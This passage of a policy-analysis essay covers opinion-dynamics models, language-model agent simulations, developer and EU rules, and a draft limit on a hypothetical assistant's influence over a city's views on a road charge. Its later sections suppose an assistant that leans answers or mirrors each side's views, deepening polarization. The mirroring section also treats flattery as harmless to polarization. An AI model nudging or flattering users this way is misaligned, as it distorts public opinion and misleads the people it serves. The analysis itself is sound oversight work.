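Noah Friedkin and his colleagues tested the Friedkin–Johnsen rule on questions without a correct answer. In one experiment, 30 groups of four people discussed 15 dilemmas, such as how good the odds should be before someone takes a risk. Each person recorded their opinion before and after each discussion, then divided 100 chips among the group's members, including themselves, to show who had influenced them. The chips determine the weights in W, and the share a person keeps measures their stubbornness. Predictions based on these weights followed the final opinions closely. But people might have given another member more chips because they noticed that they had ended up near that member's view, which would make the model look better than it is.

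*(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) points out that psychologists who study group discussion usually expect the group to reach a consensus, and may demand one. If a group agrees because the experimenter asked it to, that is poor evidence that people would agree without being asked.

Károly Takács, Andreas Flache and Michael Mäs tested for repulsion in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016). They controlled which opinions participants saw in one experiment and let participants exchange opinions in another. Neither a large difference of opinion nor dislike of the other person made participants move further from that person's opinion. Instead, they moved towards it, roughly in proportion to the distance between the two opinions. Averaging predicts this, and the result is evidence against both repulsion and a sharp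 confidence bound. It is not conclusive, because participants in an experiment read opinions that they might ignore at home, and the earlier study of personality states did find some repulsion.

Attraction therefore has the best support, attachment to a starting opinion has some, and a fixed cut-off and repulsion have less. The limits on homogenization and polarization cover five years, but all of these experiments were much shorter, and the follow-up of persuasive conversations lasted only ten months.

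### Different explanations for the same opinions

Even perfect records of people's opinions may not reveal which rule produced them. Statisticians call this a problem of identification. Suppose the driver moves from 0.40 to 0.50 between two surveys, while her brother moves from 0.80 to 0.70. At least three explanations fit exactly:

- They follow DeGroot's rule, and each gives the other a weight of 0.25.
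- They follow the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with λ = 2/3, each gives the remaining weight to the other, and they have already settled.
- They never discuss the charge. Both consult an assistant fixed at 0.60, and each moves halfway towards it.

| Explanation | Opinions at the next survey | Long-run opinions if the assistant switches to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.60 for both |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.50 and 0.70 |
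| Shared assistant | 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.80 for both |

A third survey would show whether the siblings had settled. But no number of surveys could distinguish DeGroot's rule from the shared assistant, because under both explanations each sibling's distance from 0.60 halves at every step. A regulator needs to distinguish them, since the assistant has no influence under the first explanation and complete control under the second. The regulator would have to intervene, for example by giving the brother new information and checking whether the driver's opinion changes too.

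The problem grows with the size of the group. In an averaging model of 1,000 people, each person has 999 unknown weights, and each observed step gives only one equation per person. Without other information, a researcher would need to observe at least 999 steps during which nobody's weights changed. Xing and colleagues note that data from online discussions usually contain only a few observations of each person.

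Long-run outcomes don't always distinguish averaging from Bayesian learning either. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) notes that both can lead a group that communicates repeatedly to the truth. The paper itself studies people who act one after another and treat earlier choices naively. In that setting, adding connections can substantially change the group's chance of getting the right answer, whereas under DeGroot's rule it makes no difference in large networks. An experimenter can therefore choose a setting where the rules make different predictions.

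Yes-or-no answers make it even harder to tell rival explanations apart. A resident who starts at 0.75 and whose contacts all stay at 0.60 settles at 0.63 if λ is 0.2 and at about 0.61 if λ is 0.04. She answers yes throughout in both cases, so her answers can't be used to tell the two values of λ apart. But a constant weekly push would eventually move her opinion by 5 times the size of the push in the first case and 25 times in the second.

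Xing and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether binary answers are compatible with a Friedkin–Johnsen model. In one example, they simulated ten people over nine steps. Each person started with an opinion of 0.25 or 0.75 and had one of four levels of stubbornness. The first answers revealed everyone's starting opinion, but that still left about a million (4^10) combinations of stubbornness. More than one combination could reproduce the whole sequence of answers, even though the program's input included who influenced whom.

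The method's guarantee also assumes that few people are close to the threshold between yes and no, which may not hold in an evenly divided city. All the test data came from simulated Friedkin–Johnsen populations, so the results don't show how often real people's answers would rule the model out.

### The empirical critique and the modellers' reply

Many opinion models have never undergone even this kind of test. Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, describe a persistent "validation gap" between theory and observation. They warn that models without a systematic basis in behavioural data can be internally consistent but irrelevant to the real world. Chuang and Rogers observe that some models borrowed from physics reproduce opinion patterns seen on social media despite having little basis in psychology. Such a match proves little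 because, as the siblings' example shows, a model can produce the right pattern through the wrong mechanism.

Dino Carpentras made the criticism directly in *Why We Are Failing at Connecting Opinion Dynamics to the Empirical World* (2023). Some of his other work concerns measurement. Survey answers rank people's opinions, but many models also require the distances between those opinions. Suppose equal numbers of people choose each of five answers, from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour", and a modeler codes these as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule with ε = 0.3, everyone eventually agrees on 0.5. If the same answers really stand for 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.75 and 1, the gap of 0.35 between the third and fourth never closes, and the population splits into two camps.

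Modellers often reply that they are trying to explain, not to forecast. Joshua Epstein's essay *Why Model?* (2008) gives the example of plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes without predicting when or where the next one will happen. Similarly, Hegselmann and Krause showed that lasting division doesn't require hostility. This is a discovery about what their assumptions imply, and it holds even if no real person has a confidence bound of exactly 0.2.

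The reply defends that kind of work well, but it doesn't help someone who wants to enforce a limit. A claim that an assistant will keep the variance of opinions above 80 per cent of its baseline for five years is a forecast, even if it depends on stated assumptions. Explanations need evidence too. A model can show that bounded confidence could have divided a city, but showing that it did requires evidence that the residents ignored views far from their own.

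### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments on networks of people are expensive and slow, so some researchers give language models opinions and let them talk to one another. The models exchange arguments in ordinary language, which looks more realistic than averaging numbers. It is unclear whether their opinions change for the same reasons as people's.

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of language model agents with DeGroot's predictions. Twenty agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, discussed subjects such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work for 80 rounds. The researchers told each agent how much weight to give its own view and its neighbours', and a separate model scored every message. Across 315 discussions, the agents usually came close to agreement, with a final standard deviation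 averaging 0.083 on a 0-to-1 scale.

But the opinion the agents agreed on was not the one DeGroot's rule predicted. The typical error was 0.32, almost a third of the scale. The rule correctly predicted whether the agents would end up for, neutral or against in 32 per cent of cases, no better than guessing. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began mostly against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, the drift was towards support.

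The speed of agreement did match the theory. In DeGroot's model, disagreement eventually halves about every

ln 2 / (−ln r)

steps, where r is the absolute value of the second-largest eigenvalue of W. For the driver, her brother and his colleague, r is 1/2, which is why the gap between the driver and the colleague halved at every step. A simulation like this might therefore help a researcher study how connections between language models affect the speed of agreement. It is poor evidence about where people's average opinion will end up, and a limit on the average depends on exactly that.

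*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) separates the effect of conversation from the models' own tendencies. The researchers used six language models and had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements for five rounds. They split each change of opinion into a pull towards the other agent, a pull towards the model's built-in opinion on the topic, a tendency to agree with any statement, and a pull towards the first opinion expressed. To distinguish the built-in opinion from the tendency to agree, they also asked about the opposite of each statement. An agent that prefers pizza accepts "Pizza is better than sushi" and rejects "Pizza is not better than sushi", while an agent that tends to agree with any statement accepts both.

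In all six models, the built-in opinion alone explained more of the changes than any other factor. In the full analysis, the other agent's influence tended to be larger for GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but those two models also changed their opinions least. Some agents failed to adopt an extreme opinion even before the discussion began. Researchers who use such agents should therefore measure their built-in opinions first, and not count drift towards those opinions as social influence.

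Larger groups show the same problem. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control. Adding a shared built-in opinion to the classical models reduced the error in the predicted average by up to 88 per cent. Adding stubbornness barely helped, and a model in which agents ignored one another did remarkably well. Other researchers have found that DeGroot or Friedkin–Johnsen rules fit small groups of language models, so the result may depend on the language model and the prompts. Probine and colleagues also caution that the shared opinion could partly reflect the prompts and how they measured opinions.

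Mathematically, a built-in opinion acts like an assistant with a fixed opinion that everyone already consults. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the agents gave a weight of about 0.29 to a built-in opinion of 0.93 on a 0-to-1 scale, and only 0.04 to their starting opinions. In a balanced network, the starting opinions would contribute 12 per cent of the settled average. A constant push from a second assistant could move that average by at most about 3 times the size of the push. Without the built-in opinion, and with the same weight on starting opinions, the limit would be about 26 times. A developer who tested an assistant on these agents could therefore greatly underestimate its cumulative effect on people.

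Changing the language model can also change the result. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) put 100 agents on networks that ranged from fully mixed to fully segregated by opinion. The agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after every part has been replaced. Half strongly agreed at the start and half strongly disagreed. With Llama 3.2, most agents moved towards agreement on every network except the fully segregated one, and they moved fastest where the two sides mixed most. With Gemma 3, the population stayed split in half on every network.

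Mixing agents changed their opinions with Llama but not with Gemma, so a researcher's conclusion about people would depend on which model they used. Even with Gemma, many agents moved towards agreement in the more mixed networks once they were also told how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. The simulation could not test whether disagreement repels people, because the researchers programmed agents to move one step away whenever they rejected an argument.

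In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten agents answer a questionnaire about electric-car subsidies over 20 rounds, both with discussion and without it, a control that most such simulations need. The standard deviation of opinions, on a 0-to-1 scale, began at about 0.24. For Claude Opus 5, it fell to 0.08 with discussion and 0.07 without, so the agents would have converged anyway. The Friedkin–Johnsen model still fitted the discussions best in all five runs. For GPT-4.1, the standard deviation rose to 0.30 without discussion but fell to 0.17 with it, so discussion did bring those agents' opinions closer together.

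The effect of discussion also depended on how the researchers set up the agents. When they gave agents firm positions on one side or the other, no agent left its side without discussion, but about 40 per cent of the Claude Opus 5 agents did after hearing the others. A simulation therefore needs a no-discussion control for each language model and each set of instructions.

These findings weaken some of the earlier evidence about assistants. In the simulation by Qiu and colleagues, both camps of agents ran on the same model, so they may have come to agree by drifting towards its built-in opinion. Repeating a simulation with several language models would expose many such errors, but even models that agree may share biases from similar training data, so only a comparison with people can show that the agents are suitable stand-ins.

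### Matching the evidence to the use

How closely a model has to match people depends on what it is used for. A model can rank two assistants by their effects on opinion, or put bounds on those effects, without forecasting them accurately. The existing experiments come closest to supporting explanations based on attraction to others' opinions and attachment to starting opinions, but none yet supports a five-year forecast for a city.

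| Use | Example | Validation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Showing how a slight lean could move a whole city | Experiments showing that people respond to one another in the assumed way, and a check that the result doesn't depend on arbitrary details such as how answers are coded |
| Ranking designs | Choosing between two versions of an assistant | The same ranking under every plausible rule and, if the agents are language models, with several different ones; agreement with trials on people for at least some pairs of versions |
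| Bounding | Setting a weekly push that keeps the average within 0.02 of its baseline | Evidence that λ stays above the assumed value for the whole period, and that a more favourable message never makes anyone less favourable |
| Forecasting | Predicting the average and variance of opinions in five years | Accurate predictions, published in advance, for cities and periods that the modeler didn't use to fit the model, including some in which the assistant changed |

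## Existing rules and what a testable specification would say

Researchers don't yet have the evidence to set a numerical limit on an assistant's weekly push. Companies and EU legislators have nevertheless written rules about influence on whole populations. These rules describe the harm without setting a threshold for how much influence is too much.

### What developers promise

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. It describes how the company wants its general-access Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic reasons that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have "an outsized effect on society". Claude should therefore help people weigh evidence for themselves and avoid encouraging "a homogenization of views". By default, it should give balanced information on political questions and not volunteer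 political opinions. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn the balance off, for example in a debate-practice app.

In the constitution, Anthropic comes close to a population-level rule when it suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Its reason is that Claude's decisions work more like policies than individual choices. Anthropic's examples concern requests that a few people might misuse, but the exercise would also suit a question about the road charge. But the constitution's guidance on influence includes no measure of a population's opinions, no baseline and no test for a breach. Its warning sign for manipulation is influence that Claude wouldn't feel comfortable disclosing, so this sign would not reveal a lean that nobody knew about.

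OpenAI (2025) made a similar commitment in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It said it would not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation that is "targeted or scaled", for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic processes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes a pledge never to use system messages, the instructions OpenAI adds to conversations, to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Users can still override objectivity with an explicit request. OpenAI has since reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including human agency, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

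The pledge about system messages covers only what OpenAI does intentionally, so a lean that arose by accident in training would not break it. OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec with an evaluation suite announced in March in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The suite uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. It could reveal a model that refuses to present one side of an argument, but a slight lean is harder to find because detecting it takes thousands of answers to the same question.

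### What EU law covers

Anthropic and OpenAI chose these rules and can change them. Two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, create legal duties, but Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a model which gradually biases what people write and read is probably still legal. Their argument goes through the provisions that might apply:

- Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document how it trained and tested the model. It is unclear whether this includes testing for a tendency to tilt opinions.
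- Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a subtle bias qualifies.
- Strict rules for high-risk systems cover AI that its maker intends for influencing votes. A general assistant has no such purpose.
- Organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public must label it, unless a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This wouldn't normally apply to a private answer or an edited post.
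- Article 34 of the Digital Services Act makes very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, assess systemic risks, including harm to civic discourse and elections. Nobody has yet shown that biased outputs cause such harm, so courts might not count them.

Tsirtsis and colleagues' argument is partly out of date because it describes the AI Act as not yet in force. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

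The argument also leaves out the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they meet the Act's duties. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories with the most capable models must assess, and its description includes the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, but they choose those levels themselves. EU rules therefore cover strategic influence on public opinion. An accidental lean fits the code's description poorly, so the gap that Tsirtsis and colleagues identify is narrower than they suggest but still exists.

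Their reading of Article 34 may be too cautious as well. The article covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so a platform can't wait for proof of harm before assessing the risk. But it sets no baseline or threshold, so a company could assess the risk as small and be hard to contradict. It also applies only to services that the Commission has designated. That includes an AI feature inside a designated social network, but a separate assistant is covered only if the Commission designates it too.

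The figures of 10²⁵ operations and 45 million users determine which companies have duties. Unlike Germany's threshold for television audiences, they don't indicate how much influence is too much.

### A complete draft

Suppose a company wants to release an assistant called Wayfarer in the city considering the road charge. The draft below would limit Wayfarer's effect on opinions about the charge. "Measured" means the company or an auditor has collected the figure, and "assumed" means the draft relies on something nobody has established for this city.

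| Entry | Draft | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Should the city charge drivers to enter the centre?", answered from 0 to 10 and divided by ten | Value judgement |
| Population | All adults in the city, whether or not they use Wayfarer | Value judgement |
| Starting opinions | Standard deviation of 0.25 in a survey before release | Measured |
| Measures | Average, variance, and Esteban–Ray index with α = 1 and three equal bins | Value judgement |
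| Baseline | Wayfarer giving reference answers approved by editors from both sides | Value judgement |
| Thresholds | Average within 0.02 of the baseline; variance at least 80 per cent of it; index never more than 0.02 above it for four months in a row | Value judgement |
| Horizon | 60 months | Value judgement |
| Probability | At least 0.95 that all three thresholds hold throughout | Value judgement |
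| Stubbornness | λ of at least 0.02 a week | Assumed |
| Models | Friedkin–Johnsen; weighted median with weight λ on starting opinions; Friedkin–Johnsen with a confidence bound between 0.1 and 0.3 | Assumed |
| Use | At most one exchange on the charge per user per week, from the company's logs | Measured |
| Effect of an answer | Readers move by a twentieth of the answer's lean, scored from −1 to 1 | Assumed |
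| Limit on outputs | Average lean within 0.008 of the reference answers, separately for users who seem to be for, against or undecided | Assumed, since it follows from other assumptions |
| Monitoring | A survey of the same 10,000 users every three months, half of whom receive the reference answers | Value judgement about cost and false alarms |

λ is set at 0.02 a week, below the earlier estimates of 0.04 and 0.024, because a lower λ makes the limit stricter. At this value, the average can move by at most 0.02 if each user's weekly push is at most 0.0004, which corresponds to a lean of 0.008. If answers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an auditor needs about 2,450 answers from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.008. The auditor has to repeat this test for each of the three groups of users.

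The limit on outputs keeps the average within 0.02 in the first two models, no matter which residents use Wayfarer. In the model with a confidence bound, this is guaranteed only if every resident receives the same push. The company therefore has to simulate the city with only some residents using Wayfarer, for a range of values of λ and the confidence bound, and apply a sequential test to each combination. If any combination fails, the company has to tighten the limit.

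The company can monitor the effect because it can run the baseline assistant. But users who receive the reference answers still talk to friends who receive the ordinary ones. If people give 2 per cent of the weight they share out to others, the survey shows only about half of the total effect, so a shift of 0.02 appears as a difference of about 0.01. With 5,000 people in each half and a correlation of 0.7 between each person's earlier and later answers, the survey has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The company should expect about one false alarm from the 20 surveys over five years, even if the two versions have the same effect.

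### Testing the draft on a common lean

Suppose Wayfarer's answers lean 0.05 further towards the charge than the reference answers do. If everyone asks once a week, each person receives a weekly push of 0.0025 and the average eventually rises by 0.125. The draft rightly forbids this.

If only one resident in a thousand asks each week, the average rises by about 0.0001. Wayfarer still fails the audit, although its effect on the city is negligible. This is a false alarm by the draft's own standard, and it happens because the limit is set for the case where every user asks weekly. A limit based on average use would avoid the false alarm, but would allow large pushes on a few people with many followers.

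The opposite error occurs if the editors share Wayfarer's lean. The reference answers then also lean by 0.05, so neither the audit nor the surveys detect a difference. Wayfarer passes, even though the city's average is 0.125 higher than it would be with truly neutral answers.

### Testing the draft on mirroring

In the earlier example, the city is split between 0.3 and 0.7, and each side talks only to itself. Wayfarer leans 0.05 against the charge with opponents and 0.05 in favour with supporters. With weekly use, the two sides eventually move to 0.175 and 0.825. The average stays at 0.5, but the Esteban–Ray index rises from 0.10 to about 0.16, three times the permitted increase. Auditors detect the problem because they test supporters and opponents separately.

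The auditors could miss it if Wayfarer infers people's views from months of saved conversations, because their test accounts have no such history. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* also raises a concern about long use, describing feedback loops in which users who spend a long time with AI systems find their views consistently validated. The survey would probably catch what the auditors miss, because its participants are ordinary users.

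The draft is also too strict with an assistant that echoes its users. If Wayfarer repeats an opponent's view back to her, the answer leans against the charge and fails the audit, but her opinion probably doesn't move. The assumption that readers move by a twentieth of an answer's lean is wrong for readers who already agree with the answer. Polarization is therefore not a reason to discourage such flattery, though there may be other reasons.

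### Testing the draft on an accurate correction

Chatbots can change mistaken beliefs. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at Cornell University and MIT found chatbot dialogues effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories. Suppose half the city believes the earlier false rumour about the cost of the road charge, and the believers' support falls by 0.20 as a result. If Wayfarer's correction returns them to their previous opinions, the city's average support rises by 0.10.

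If the editors approved the reference answers before the rumour began, those answers don't mention it. The draft then counts the correction as a push five times larger than the limit allows and forbids it. This is the clearest wrong result, since the rule would protect a false belief because it was widespread. The correction stays within the limit on variance, leaving it at about 86 per cent of its baseline.

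Adding the correct price to the reference answers would fix this if the editors acted quickly enough. Exempting all accurate statements would be worse, because Wayfarer could then shift the city's opinion using only true answers, by correcting every error that hurt support for the charge and ignoring every error that helped it. An exemption would therefore have to require equal attention to errors on both sides, which again calls for editorial judgement.

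### Auditing outputs for balance

A regulator could check whether the assistant's answers are balanced instead of using opinion models. This check requires no estimate of stubbornness and no map of who influences whom, and an auditor can finish it before the assistant's release. It can also identify a cause that the company can remove.

Tsirtsis and colleagues did such an audit of "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the model Grok to give context for posts. They reproduced the feature from X's published instructions and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Another language model classified the 1,170 resulting claims. About 35 per cent of the claims about pro-choice posts supported the post, compared with a majority of those about pro-life posts. After adjusting for repeated measurements, they estimated the gap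 at 24 percentage points (95 per cent interval 9 to 38).

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline that Grok should challenge mainstream narratives, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Opinion dynamics models could not have identified that guideline as the cause. The audit covered only one topic and used posts from 2016, but a regulator could repeat it on other topics at little cost.

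The audit's weakness is that balance isn't always the right target. An auditor who counted claims for and against the road charge might penalize Wayfarer for correcting the rumour. The audit also can't show how much a 24-point gap would move public opinion.

### Monitoring opinion after release

The other option is to release the assistant and track people's opinions. The best argument for this is that it measures what a regulator cares about. Surveys can reveal effects that no model predicted, including those that depend on saved conversations or on how users talk to their friends. If opinions don't change, the regulator doesn't need to settle which update rule people follow.

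Ordinary polls can't separate the assistant's effect from that of fuel prices or an election campaign. Giving some users the reference answers largely solves this, but it requires the company's cooperation and brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

Monitoring also detects a lean late. If everyone used Wayfarer weekly and its answers had a lean of 0.05, the first survey, after 13 weeks, would very probably detect it. By then, the city's average would have risen by about 0.029, which is above the limit. Even if the company corrected the answers immediately, the shift would take about 34 weeks to halve, and a referendum might be held in that time.

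An audit before release and surveys afterwards would together catch most of the failures described here, without anyone having to choose an opinion model. But the company could not use them to decide how large a lean is acceptable. The limit in the draft is 0.008, which would double if λ were 0.04.
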